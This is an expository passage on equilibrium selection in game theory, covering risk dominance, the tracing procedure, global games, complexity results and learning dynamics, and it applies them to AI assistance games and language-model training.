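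Harsanyi and Selten derived the product formula from axioms. One axiom requires the answer to depend only on which strategy is best against each belief about the other player. Suppose each hunter loses 2 whenever the other hunts stag, perhaps because the hunt tramples their crops. Hunting stag together now gives each hunter 2, and hunting hare together still gives each 3, so hare becomes payoff-dominant. But neither hunter can avoid the damage by changing their own strategy, so the losses from switching are still 1 and 3, and hare is still risk-dominant by 9 to 1.

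The two criteria can't conflict in a common-payoff game of this size. A player who deviates from either equilibrium on their own ends up in one of the same two mismatched outcomes, so they always lose more by deviating from the better equilibrium. A developer choosing between two joint policies for an assistance game therefore gets the same answer from both criteria, unless the policies tie. Conflicts arise when players have separate payoffs, as with competing AI providers or agents that represent different principals.

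Risk dominance also gives an argument for Nash's bargaining rule. Suppose two parties each name a deal, and get it if they name the same one and nothing otherwise. A party that switches alone from an agreed deal loses its whole payoff, so the product of the two parties' losses is the product of their payoffs, which Nash's rule maximises. In the earlier bargaining example, the deal (1, 1) has a product of 1, so it risk-dominates (4/3, 2/3), which has a product of 8/9.

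### The tracing procedure

Multiplying losses doesn't extend easily to larger games, so Harsanyi and Selten used a method called the tracing procedure. Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2010), in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions*, describe it as a gradual change from an easy game to the real one. In the easy game G₀, each player's payoff depends only on their own strategy and their prior beliefs about the others, so each has an obvious best choice. At time t, the players face the game

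G_t = (1 − t) × G₀ + t × G,

where G is the real game. As t goes from 0 to 1, the equilibrium moves along a path that ends at an equilibrium of G. For almost all games there is only one such path from the starting point, so the procedure selects a single equilibrium.

Suppose Ana thinks Bob will hunt stag with probability 0.9, and Bob thinks Ana will do so with probability 0.5. At the start, Ana expects 3.6 from stag and hunts it, while Bob expects only 2 and hunts hare. As t rises, Bob's actual choice counts for more in Ana's payoff, so stag is worth 3.6 × (1 − t) to her. This falls below the 3 she would get from hare when t passes 1/6, and she switches. Bob would have switched to stag at t = 1/2 if Ana had kept hunting it, but she is already hunting hare by then. The procedure therefore ends with both hunting hare.

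The result depends on the prior beliefs, so they need to be justified. To compare two equilibria, Harsanyi and Selten assumed that each player is unsure how confident the other is, and treats every level of confidence from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A partner hunts stag only if they are more than 3/4 confident that the other player will too, so the prior probability of stag is 1/4. Stag then has an expected payoff of 1 and hare a payoff of 3, and the path stays at hare throughout, which agrees with the product formula.

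### Second thoughts about payoff dominance

In the 1988 theory, payoff dominance takes priority over risk dominance, so the solution of the stag hunt is for both players to hunt stag. Harsanyi dropped payoff dominance in 1995 in a new theory that relies on risk dominance alone, and Selten published a theory the same year that also measures only risk. Payoff dominance had always fitted the 1988 theory awkwardly, because it is based on what would be good for the players as a group, whereas the rest of the theory is about what each player has reason to do individually.

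Robert Aumann made the problem harder in 1990 with a different stag hunt. Both hunters get 9 if they both hunt stag and 7 if they both hunt hare, but if they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter gets 0. If one hunter promises beforehand to hunt stag, the other learns nothing from it, because a hunter who plans to hunt hare would make the same promise in order to get 8 instead of 7. In Skyrms's version, a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the other hunter does, and so gains nothing from a false promise.

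I think the objection is weaker for a developer who trains both players, because that developer can train them to play the better equilibrium without relying on promises.

 It has its full force when one of the players is a person, or when separate companies train the agents.

### Global games

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme found a different argument for risk dominance in 1993. They showed that a little private uncertainty about payoffs can leave a game with only one equilibrium, and that in games with two players who each have two strategies, this equilibrium is the risk-dominant one. Economists call games with this kind of uncertainty global games.

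Suppose a hare is worth x instead of 3, every value of x is equally likely beforehand, and each hunter measures x with a private error of up to 0.05. A hunter who measures more than 4 hunts hare whatever the other does, and a hunter who measures less than 0 hunts stag.

A hunter who measures exactly 4 does better hunting hare. The partner is equally likely to have measured more or less, and hunts hare if they measured more, so stag is worth at most 2, while hare is worth 4. The same reasoning then applies to slightly lower measurements, because partners who measured 4 also hunt hare, and it continues down to 2, where stag and hare are worth the same. Starting from 0, the reverse argument shows that hunters who measure less than 2 hunt stag. The only equilibrium is to hunt hare above 2 and stag below it. This matches risk dominance, because a hunter who switches alone loses 4 − x at stag and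 x at hare, and the first loss is larger only when x is below 2.

When x is 3, both hunters know it is well below 4, but this isn't common knowledge. Their measurements can differ by 0.1, so a hunter who measures 3 has to consider a partner who measured 3.1, who has to consider a hunter who measured 3.2, and so on. After ten steps, this reaches a hunter who measured 4, for whom stag might never be worthwhile.

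Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied the idea to currency crises in 1998. Speculators gain from attacking a currency only if enough others attack too, so when everyone knows the state of the economy exactly, both an attack and no attack can be equilibria. When each speculator instead observes the state with a small private error, there is a single threshold, and speculators attack if the economy looks weaker to them than that.

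The main objection is that the result depends on what information the players have. Suppose the hunters also see a public forecast of x, and all errors are normally distributed. If the forecast has a standard error of 0.1, the private measurements need a standard error below about 0.009 to guarantee a single equilibrium whatever the forecast. If both have a standard error of 0.1 and the forecast is 3, there is again one equilibrium in which the hunters almost always hunt stag and another in which they almost always hunt hare. In larger games, the selected equilibrium can also depend on how the private errors are distributed.

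Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz extended the objection in 2007 by proving that, if players can be uncertain enough about payoffs, any strategy that rational players might choose becomes the only rational choice after some small change in their beliefs. A different kind of doubt could therefore make stag the only rational choice. A developer who relies on a global game needs evidence that users have the doubts it assumes. Published documentation changes those doubts by giving everyone the same information.

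### Rules that ignore labels

Neither risk dominance nor payoff dominance chooses between the conventions in the drink game, and no rule that ignores labels can. Swapping the labels of the two buttons leaves every payoff unchanged but turns "left for coffee, right for tea" into "left for tea, right for coffee". A rule that ignores labels must give the same answer before and after the swap, so it can't choose either convention.

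The rule also can't choose any other equilibrium with a payoff above 0.5. Suppose that under the rule, a person who wants coffee presses left with probability q. After the swap, that person presses left with probability 1 − q. The two probabilities must be equal, so q is 1/2. The same is true for a person who wants tea. The press therefore carries no information, and the robot can do no better than guess. Harsanyi and Selten's theory is designed so that names don't affect the solution, so its solution to the drink game is babbling.

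Making the buttons different doesn't always let the rule select one convention. If the right button is stiff and pressing it reduces the payoff by 0.1, each convention has an average payoff of 0.95, because the person presses the stiff button half the time. Swapping the names of the drinks now turns each convention into the other, so the same argument applies. If the person also wants coffee three times in four, the average payoff is 0.975 when the stiff button is for tea and 0.925 when it is for coffee. The rule can then select the better convention, because the two buttons differ and so do the two drinks.

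The limit also applies only to a single round. If the players repeat the game and the robot learns after each round whether it served the right drink, the person can press a random button in the first round. From then on, both can take that button to mean the drink the person wanted in that round. This rule doesn't depend on which button is left or right, and the expected loss is half a drink. Machine-learning researchers have also trained agents to ignore labels, so that agents from separate training runs can work together.

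### Focal points and shared signals

People usually have information that a table of payoffs leaves out. Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that they use it to coordinate on focal points. If the menu above the machine lists coffee on the left and tea on the right, most people will know which button to press.

A focal point can be useful even if it doesn't work for everyone. If a robot follows the menu and 80% of people do too, while the rest do the opposite, the average payoff is 0.8. Babbling gives an average of 0.5, so following the menu is better as long as more than half of people read it as the robot does. But what stands out can vary between groups, and a developer can't learn this from the payoffs.

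Correlated equilibrium, which Aumann proposed in 1974, uses a shared random signal instead. A device draws a combination of strategies at random and tells each player their own part. The distribution it draws from is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by ignoring this advice when the others follow it. In the version of Chicken where a crash gives each driver −10, the drivers average −0.1 each if they randomise independently at the mixed equilibrium. If a traffic light picks at random who goes first, they average 0, and neither gains by ignoring it.

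In the drink game, a device could recommend each convention half the time. The pair would always get a payoff of 1, and the distribution would treat the buttons alike. The proof about labels doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the players randomise independently. But the device has to refer to buttons and drinks in a way that both players understand. A coin toss alone isn't enough, because "heads means left for coffee" is itself a convention.

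The robot's maker might as well publish the convention directly. Choosing between two conventions takes one bit. With ten buttons and ten drinks there are 3,628,800 conventions, and choosing one takes 22 bits. A random signal is more useful in a game like Chicken, where a fixed rule would always favour the same player.

Other selection methods require a designer to publish more. Reproducing an equilibrium selected with a KL penalty requires the reference policy and the penalty weight as well as the preference data, and the tracing procedure requires the prior beliefs. Publication works only if people read what the designer publishes or already behave as it describes.

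### Finding the best equilibrium

Even an agreed rule for picking an equilibrium may take too much computation to follow. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff in a two-player game is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can always do it quickly, even when given the full table of payoffs.

When players share the same payoffs, finding the best equilibrium is easy from a full payoff table, because it is the largest entry. But the table for an assistance game is usually far too large to write down. As Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note, a game with N possible preferences, H human actions and A assistant actions has H^N × A^H pairs of deterministic policies. That is 16 for the drink game, but 10²⁰ for a game with ten of each. Francis Chu and Joseph Halpern proved in 2001 that finding the best pair is NP-hard even in common-payoff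 games where each player moves only once after an initial chance event. Letting one player commit first doesn't make the problem easier, because each player's best commitment is to play their part of the best equilibrium.

Correlated equilibria are easier to compute because their conditions are linear inequalities, so linear programming can find the best one in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. The same method finds a maximal lottery when a preference game has a manageable list of responses. Linear programming doesn't help much with assistance games, because the table is still too large and no random mixture of policy pairs can do better than the best single pair.

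### Following the path to one equilibrium

Even if a developer would accept any equilibrium, finding one can still be hard. Computer scientists compare the task to a problem called End of the Line, which involves a network of up to 2^n points, each with at most one arrow in and one arrow out. Two small circuits compute the next and previous points. Given a point where a path starts, the problem is to find any other point where a path starts or ends. One must exist, but following the path could take exponentially many steps. PPAD is the class of search problems that reduce to this one.

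Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng showed in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) that finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is as hard as any problem in PPAD. Finding an approximate equilibrium is just as hard if the permitted error, the most a player could gain by switching strategies, shrinks as an inverse power of the number of strategies.

The tracing procedure's result is even harder to compute, because it requires finding the end of one particular path. Goldberg and colleagues prove that finding the equilibrium it selects is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. This holds even for approximate equilibria of two-player games, with starting games of the kind Harsanyi and Selten prescribed. The proof builds games whose equilibrium path follows a given line in the network, so finding the selected equilibrium also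 finds where the line ends.

A regulator could easily check that a developer's proposed pair of strategies is an equilibrium, just as it is easy to check that a point is the end of some line. But there is no obvious short proof that the point is the end of the right line, so the regulator might be unable to confirm that the equilibrium is the one the rule selects.

Other path-following methods have the same problem. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011) describes several that economists developed to identify a plausible equilibrium. The Lemke-Howson algorithm, a classic method for two-player games, follows a path that depends on an initial choice. Goldberg and colleagues show that finding any of the equilibria it could reach is PSPACE-complete, so no algorithm can always find one in polynomial time unless every problem in PSPACE can be solved in polynomial time.

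These are worst-case results, and the tracing procedure is easy to carry out by hand in the stag hunt. They are still a serious problem for a theory meant to cover every game, because it requires players to work out the solution separately and rely on each other to do the same, which they can't do if the calculation is infeasible.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Some results about approximate equilibria assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which OpenAI refuted in October 2026. ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each. It stated that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI's algorithm takes time of about 2^(n log log n/√(log n)), ignoring constants in the exponent, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation*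 (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation.

The table lists the assumptions behind each hardness result. In the last two rows, the permitted error is a small constant, and N is the number of strategies.

| Task | Assumption behind the hardness result | Effect of the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Find the best equilibrium | P ≠ NP | None |
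| Guarantee more than about 63% of the best value in an assistance game | P ≠ NP (RP ≠ NP for learning) | None |
| Find the tracing procedure's choice | P ≠ PSPACE | None |
| Find any equilibrium, with an error that shrinks as N grows | PPAD is not contained in P | None |
| Find any approximate equilibrium much faster than N^(log N) | End of the Line takes nearly exponential time | The assumption remains open |
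| Find a nearly best approximate equilibrium much faster than N^(log N) | ETH | The assumption is false |

The figure N^(log N) comes from an algorithm by Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta. They showed that a game always has an approximate equilibrium in which each player picks at random from a short list of strategies. The length of this list grows only with log N. Trying all such lists takes a computer longer than any fixed power of N but much less than exponential time.

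The result that lost its support appears in *Approximating the best Nash Equilibrium in n^o(log n)-time breaks the Exponential Time Hypothesis*, by Braverman, Ko and Weinstein. Aviad Rubinstein outlines the usual method for such results in *Settling the Complexity of Approximate Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2017). The method turns a 3-SAT problem with n variables into a problem of size N, where N is about 2^√n, so n is about (log N)². If 3-SAT takes time 2^n, the new problem therefore takes time N^(log N).

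The conclusion may still be true, since a false assumption doesn't make the results derived from it false. It is also supported by earlier work that Braverman and colleagues cite, in which Hazan and Krauthgamer showed that the task is at least as hard as finding a small group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network. A weaker version of ETH would be almost as useful. OpenAI's algorithm is still slower than 2^(n^0.99) for large enough n, and if 3-SAT needs that much time, the same reduction gives a bound of about N^((log N)^0.98).

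Rubinstein's own theorem is about finding any approximate equilibrium, and it assumes that End of the Line, rather than 3-SAT, is hard. According to Tim Roughgarden's lectures, *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), an algorithm that finds one substantially faster than N^(log N) would imply an algorithm for End of the Line that takes time 2^(n^(1−δ)) for some fixed δ above zero. OpenAI's algorithm speeds up End of the Line slightly, because a 3-SAT formula can describe the circuits with only a constant-factor increase in size. But it doesn't reach 2^(n^(1−δ)) for any fixed δ above zero, so it doesn't refute the theorem's assumption.

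Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein (2015), in *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?*, had reached the same bound from a stronger conjecture. They conjectured that in games with many players, even finding strategies that leave nearly all players with little to gain by switching is as hard as any problem in PPAD. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026) relies on a version in which this takes time exponential in the number of players, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. OpenAI's algorithm improves the exponent only by a logarithmic factor, so it doesn't contradict this version. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) also lists a paper called "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD". Such a theorem would prove the conjecture's claim about nearly satisfied players, leaving only the assumption that End of the Line takes nearly exponential time.

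The refutation makes no practical difference to a developer who wants to compute an equilibrium. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

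## Learning dynamics that settle on one equilibrium

Developers usually find an equilibrium by training the players, adjusting each strategy a little at a time until the strategies stop changing. They rarely compute one from a payoff table. A developer who asks for "an equilibrium of this game" therefore gets whichever one the training algorithm reaches from its starting point.

### Learning rules

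In best-response learning, each player predicts what the other will do and plays the best reply. In fictitious play, a well-known version, each player bases this prediction on how often the other has chosen each option so far.

Replicator dynamics come from biology, where a strategy spreads if it does better than average. In Skyrms's stag hunt, suppose Ana hunts stag with probability p and Bob with probability q. Stag gives Ana 4q on average and hare gives her 3, so her probability changes at the rate

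dp/dt = p(1 − p)(4q − 3).

Bob's probability follows the same equation with p and q swapped. A player who nearly always picks the same option changes slowly because of the factor p(1 − p).

In no-regret learning, a player's regret is the total payoff the best single option would have given over all the rounds so far, minus the player's own total payoff. A no-regret rule drives the average regret per round towards zero, whatever the other players do. The standard example is multiplicative weights, also called Hedge. After each round, it multiplies the probability of each option by exp(η × payoff), where η is the step size, and rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

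With very small steps, multiplicative weights follows the replicator path, but training takes steps of finite size. In *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2025) compare multiplicative weights with two other discrete-time rules that have the same limit, one based on biological selection and one on imitation. The three can behave very differently, even in symmetric games with two players and two options each.

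### Basins of attraction in the stag hunt

The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting points from which learning reaches it. If Ana and Bob start with the same probability of hunting stag, they end up hunting stag together only if that probability is above 3/4, so the basin of the stag equilibrium is a quarter of these starting points.

If the players start with different probabilities of hunting stag, the learning rule matters too. *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (Panageas and Piliouras, 2014) computes the exact basins of attraction for a stag hunt in which stag is the better choice if the partner hunts it with probability above 2/3. Under replicator dynamics, 26.4% of starting points lead to stag. The method uses a quantity that stays constant along each path, which for Skyrms's payoffs is the ratio of p³(1 − p) to q³(1 − q). The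 boundary between the basins is the curve, other than the diagonal, on which this ratio is 1. The area beyond the curve is the share of starting points that lead to stag, which for Skyrms's payoffs is 3/4 − 3π/16, or about 16%.

| Learning in Skyrms's stag hunt | Share of starting points that lead to stag |
|---|---|
| Either rule, same starting probability for both hunters | 25% |
| Replicator dynamics, separate starting probabilities | 16.1% |
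| Gradual best-response learning, separate starting probabilities | 8.3% |

In the last row, each hunter's frequency of hunting stag moves steadily towards their current best reply. Suppose Ana starts at 0.99 and Bob at 0.5. Bob's best reply is stag and Ana's is hare. Under gradual best-response learning, Ana's frequency falls below 3/4 before Bob's rises above it, so both end up hunting hare. Under replicator dynamics, Ana's frequency barely changes at first because she rarely hunts hare, so Bob's rises above 3/4 in time for both to end up hunting stag. Two developers who start with the same game and policies could therefore get opposite results by using different learning rules.

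Panageas and Piliouras suggest judging a game by its average outcome, weighting each equilibrium by the size of its basin. For Skyrms's hunters under replicator dynamics, the average is about 3.16 each, compared with 4 at the best equilibrium. Panageas and Piliouras prove a better result for a common-payoff game in which two players get 1 for matching on one option, w for matching on the other and nothing for a mismatch. The average there is always at least about 83% of the best payoff. The worse equilibrium can be arbitrarily bad compared with the better one, but the better one's basin grows with its advantage. The average counts all starting points equally, whereas a language model starts from a policy that earlier training has shaped.

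### Learning a convention by repeated play

When two conventions are equally good, the players need a way to settle on one. Boutilier (1996), in *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates*, studies two agents who each move left or right and both receive 1 if they end up in the same place. Each agent counts the other's moves, starting with one imaginary move in each direction, and picks at random when its options tie.

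If the first moves match, the agents repeat them forever. If they don't match, each agent switches sides to meet the other, so they mismatch again. Their counts are then level, so both pick at random in the third round. Until they match, they therefore have an even chance of coordinating in each odd-numbered round, and the probability that they are still mismatched after ten rounds is 1/32.

Unequal payoffs can slow this down. Suppose matching pays 4, one kind of mismatch pays 1 and the other pays 0. If each agent starts out believing the other is equally likely to make either move, each prefers the move that could lead to the better mismatch, so they start out mismatched. They first reach a tie in the sixth round, and then only every seven rounds after that.

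Settling on one equilibrium is harder if the agents can't see each other's choices. In one version, a move fails 10% of the time and the agents see only where they both end up. Agents who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule can keep swapping sides, with beliefs that stay close to a tie without reaching it. This continues until a failed move breaks the pattern, so more reliable moves make learning slower.

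Boutilier also wants to let agents stop deliberating once they have a convention. The proposed rule discards options using only evidence both agents can see. After each outcome, each agent works out which coordinated choices would have been most likely to produce it and rules out the rest, so both always rule out the same ones. If they used private evidence, they might settle on different conventions and never reconsider. A robot that stops learning once it is privately confident about what a person's buttons mean runs this risk.

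### When learning gives signals a meaning

The drink game is the simplest case of a signalling game that the philosopher David Lewis introduced in the 1960s. Its two conventions are known as signalling systems, and babbling is another equilibrium, where learning might get stuck.

The expected payoff, as given earlier, is (1 + ab)/2, where a measures how far the person leans towards "left for coffee" and b measures how far the robot does. If each player adjusts in the direction that raises the payoff, a changes in proportion to b, and b in proportion to a. Near babbling, if both learn at the same speed, a + b grows exponentially and a − b decays towards zero. The players therefore move away from babbling unless a + b is exactly zero, and the sign of a + b determines which convention they reach.

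Learning speeds also matter, because the slower learner largely sets the convention. If the robot learns 100 times as fast as the person, the sign of 10a + b determines which convention they reach, so the person's initial habit counts ten times as much as the robot's. In the extreme case, a deployed robot's weights no longer change, and the person has to do all the adapting.

The players in this game can also reach a convention by learning only from success. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes the usual model, in which each player has an urn for each situation it can face. The person has one urn for "wants coffee" and another for "wants tea", each starting with one ball per button. The person draws a ball to choose a button, and the robot draws one to choose a drink. If the drink is correct, each player adds another ball of the kind it drew to the same urn. Argiento,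 Pemantle, Skyrms and Volkov proved in 2009 that, if both drinks are equally likely, this process reaches one of the two conventions with probability 1. By symmetry, each convention emerges half the time.

Simon Huttegger showed that success is no longer assured under replicator dynamics if one state is more common than the other. Suppose the person wants coffee three times in four. They press the right-hand button 80% of the time when they want tea and 40% of the time when they want coffee. Pressing it is some evidence that they want tea, but 60% of the (right-hand) presses still come when they want coffee, so the robot learns to serve coffee whichever button they press. The person then has no reason to make the signal clearer, and the pair can stay at an average payoff of 0.75 instead of 1.

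Huttegger and Christina Pawlowitsch found that with three or more states, learning can also stop at a partly informative equilibrium. Suppose a person is equally likely to want coffee, tea or water and has three buttons. They press the first button for either coffee or tea, and use the other two interchangeably for water. The robot serves water on the last two buttons, and sometimes coffee and sometimes tea on the first. The person gets the right drink two thirds of the time. Pressing a different button for tea wouldn't help, because the robot would serve water. The robot has no reason to serve tea on those buttons, because the person presses them only for water. Learning that starts near such an equilibrium ends at one like it, even though three buttons are enough for a perfect code.

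An uninformative equilibrium can also leave part of the robot's behaviour unspecified. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) tests whether simple learning rules reach chosen equilibria. When all senders use the same signal, the test excludes the receiver's response to an unused signal, because the equilibrium doesn't determine that response. Two robots could therefore pass such a test and still respond differently to a button that nobody pressed in training.

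### Rare mistakes in a population

Given enough time, occasional mistakes can move a population from one equilibrium to another. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, used this idea in 1993 to select between equilibria. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends there does not shrink to zero as mistakes become ever rarer.

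Suppose each of ten hunters picks the best reply to the proportions in the previous round, but picks the other option by mistake with probability ε. Stag is the best reply only if more than 75% of the hunters chose it. If everyone hunts stag, three mistakes in one round lower the share to 70%, and everyone switches to hare. Switching back takes eight mistakes in one round. The probabilities of these switches are roughly proportional to ε³ and ε⁸. With ε at 1%, the population leaves stag after about 9,000 rounds on average and leaves hare after about 2 × 10¹⁴.

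Only hunting hare is stochastically stable here. In games with two players and two options each, this method generally selects the risk-dominant equilibrium, because it remains the best reply to a wider range of proportions of players choosing each option and so takes more mistakes to upset. The method doesn't select one convention over the other in the drink game, because both take the same number of mistakes to upset.

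Reaching the long-run equilibrium may take too long to matter. With 100 hunters instead of ten, leaving stag takes 26 simultaneous mistakes, which happens about once in 3 × 10²⁸ rounds, so the population would in practice stay at whichever equilibrium it started from. Glenn Ellison showed that the time needed depends on who meets whom. If the 100 hunters stand in a circle and each hunts only with their two neighbours, hare is the best reply when at least one neighbour hunts it. Two adjacent mistakes are then enough for hare to spread round the whole circle, and such a pair occurs about once in 100 rounds.

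In 1996, James Bergin and Barton Lipman raised a deeper objection by proving that, if the mistake rate can depend on the current state of the population, suitable rates can select any strict equilibrium. For instance, suppose mistakes have probability ε when the ten hunters hunt hare but ε³ when they hunt stag. The probability of leaving stag is then of order ε⁹, compared with ε⁸ for leaving hare, so stag becomes the stable equilibrium. People might well experiment less when they are doing well, which would favour stag. They might also take more care when mistakes would reduce their payoff more, which would favour hare. We therefore need evidence about how people make mistakes before we can use the theory to predict what they will do. A developer training both players is in a better position because they set the amount of random exploration and could reduce it near the preferred equilibrium.

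### Equilibrium selection risk

Introducing an AI system can move a population into the basin of attraction of a different equilibrium, even if no one makes a mistake. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) defines the equilibrium selection risk of deploying a policy as the welfare of the equilibrium society was heading for before deployment minus the welfare of the one it heads for afterward. Welfare could be the sum of everyone's payoffs or the payoff of the worst-off person.

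Suppose 100 people all hunt stag, with partners assigned at random, and a company releases agents that reliably hunt hare for their owners. With 30 agents, 77% of a person's possible partners still hunt stag, so people keep hunting stag. With 40 agents, only 71% do, and everyone switches to hare. Each person's payoff falls from 4 to 3, although every agent did what its owner wanted. Withdrawing the agents afterwards doesn't bring back stag hunting, because by then everyone else hunts hare.

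Trivedi and colleagues emphasise that a perfectly aligned system can still move society to a worse equilibrium. They suggest that the timing, scale and interface of a deployment may affect the outcome, and the example shows how a small difference in scale could do so.

The definition is an incomplete measure of risk, though, because it gives the size of the loss if a particular shift happens but not the probability of the shift. Calculating it also requires knowing the basins of attraction, which is feasible for a stag hunt but not for a labour market. And it compares equilibria from a fixed list, whereas Trivedi and colleagues themselves argue that a powerful system changes the game people are playing.

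### The average policy and the final policy

Even in a zero-sum game, where all equilibria are equally good, learning may never settle on one. In the example of Ana, Bob and Carla's colours, red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, each by two votes to one. If a policy gives red too often, green becomes the best reply, so learning moves towards green. Blue then becomes the best reply, followed by red again.

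Multiplicative weights doesn't merely circle the equilibrium but spirals away from it. Let π* be the equilibrium, with probability 1/3 on each colour, and let π_t be the policy at step t, which plays against itself. Let m_t(y) be the win rate of colour y against π_t, minus one half. One step changes the KL divergence from π* to the current policy by

KL(π*, π_{t+1}) − KL(π*, π_t) = −η × (average of m_t under π*) + log Z_t,

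where Z_t is the average of exp(η m_t) under π_t. The first term on the right is zero, because π* ties with every policy. A policy also ties with itself, so the average of m_t under π_t is zero. Since the exponential function curves upwards, Z_t is then greater than 1 unless all the colours do equally well. The divergence therefore grows at every step.

The average of all the policies still approaches equilibrium if the steps are suitably small. If some response could clearly beat the average policy, a player would regret not having given it all along, which a no-regret rule prevents. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) lists results showing that the average can approach equilibrium while play itself diverges, repeats periodically or is chaotic.

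However, developers usually deploy the last policy rather than the average. Averaging the behaviour of thousands of versions of a language model would mean storing and running them all, and averaging their weights would give a different policy.

In other kinds of game, even the average policy may be useless. Suppose a person and a robot spend half of training in one drink convention and half in the other. They get a payoff of 1 throughout, but each player's average strategy is a coin toss, and if both toss coins independently, their expected payoff is only 0.5. In general games, no-regret learning guarantees only that the record of joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a shared distribution over outcomes from which no player would gain by committing to one fixed option instead. *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Ha, 2026) proves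 that an improved form of Hedge keeps each player's total regret below a fixed limit however long play continues, so the gap between the record of play and such an equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T rounds. The bound does not determine which equilibrium the players reach. In a stag hunt, two hunters who always hunt hare have no regret, even though both would do better if they hunted stag together.

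The improved form, called optimistic multiplicative weights or Optimistic Hedge, estimates the next payoff by extending the recent trend one step. It counts the latest payoff twice and subtracts the one before. In the colour cycle, this corrects for the rotation. With a step size of 2.5, ordinary multiplicative weights enlarges a small deviation from equilibrium by about 2.9% per step, while the optimistic version shrinks it by about 3.1%. After 50 steps, the deviation is about four times its original size with the ordinary version and about a fifth of its original size with the optimistic one.

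### Which equilibrium optimistic learning reaches

Earlier proofs that the last policy converges quickly assumed that the game has only one equilibrium. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption for preference games. It proves that, after an initial period, a bound on the distance to equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor per step (linear convergence).

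Instead of uniqueness, Chen and colleagues assume that every available response appears in at least one equilibrium. This is restrictive because it implies that an equilibrium policy ties with every response, so no response can be worse than the equilibrium. The colour cycle satisfies the condition, but a game violates it if it has two or more responses and a strict majority winner, or if it includes a response almost everyone dislikes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't cover every preference game.

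The proof also shows which equilibrium training reaches. At each step, the KL divergence between an equilibrium and the current policy changes by the same amount for every equilibrium. The equilibrium closest to the starting policy therefore remains the closest, and training converges to it. If training starts from a uniform policy, it converges to the most random equilibrium.

From any starting policy, learning without a KL penalty reaches the same equilibrium that a vanishing KL penalty would select with that policy as its reference. So if a developer removes the penalty to avoid its bias, the starting model still determines which equilibrium training reaches.

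When the assumption fails, responses that training eliminates can still affect the result. In the earlier game, people are evenly split between an answer and a refusal, 70% prefer an answer to a vague reply, and 60% prefer a refusal to one. If training starts with equal shares of all three and takes very small steps, answers do slightly better than refusals while vague replies last. By the time vague replies have disappeared, the policy gives answers about 57% of the time, although the equilibrium closest to the start is an even split. If vague replies make up only 10% of the starting policy and the rest is evenly divided, the policy ends up giving answers about 52% of the time.

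The speed guarantee is also weak for large games. The proved rate is proportional to the cube of the smallest probability in the final equilibrium. With 1,000 responses, that cube is at most one in a billion. Chen and colleagues think their bounds are looser than necessary, and optimistic learning did well in their small simulations, but they lacked the resources to test it on a language model. They also cite a proof that, for a broad class of algorithms including this one, the last policy can converge arbitrarily slowly even in games with two options. This is consistent with the proved linear rate because the constant in that rate depends on the game and can be arbitrarily small.

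### A game in which no learning rule always converges

Zero-sum games are unusually favourable for convergence. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain conditions, no rule can lead to Nash equilibrium in every game and from every starting point. The counterexample is a game from Kohlberg and Mertens.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
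|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Middle | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Top and Left form an equilibrium. Player 2 can move to Right without losing anything, then player 1 can move to Middle, player 2 to Centre, player 1 to Bottom, player 2 to Left and player 1 back to Top. Every point along the way is also an equilibrium, so the equilibria form a closed loop with six sides.

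The theorem covers deterministic rules in which the next strategies depend continuously on the current ones and players never move away from an equilibrium. Such a rule counts as convergent only if some quantity falls whenever the players are not in equilibrium and stays constant on each connected set of equilibria. In this game, a convergent rule would have to carry the whole space of strategies into a thin ring around the loop while leaving the loop itself in place. No continuous process can do this, because the ring has a hole and the space does not, just as a rubber sheet can't be pulled onto its own rim without tearing.

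Two of the conditions limit what the theorem rules out. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that the proof needs a game with exact ties between payoffs, which almost all games lack, and a measure of progress that treats all connected equilibria alike. In a game without such ties, a rule can converge trivially by moving straight towards an equilibrium picked in advance. But someone must first find and select that equilibrium, which is the problem learning was supposed to solve.

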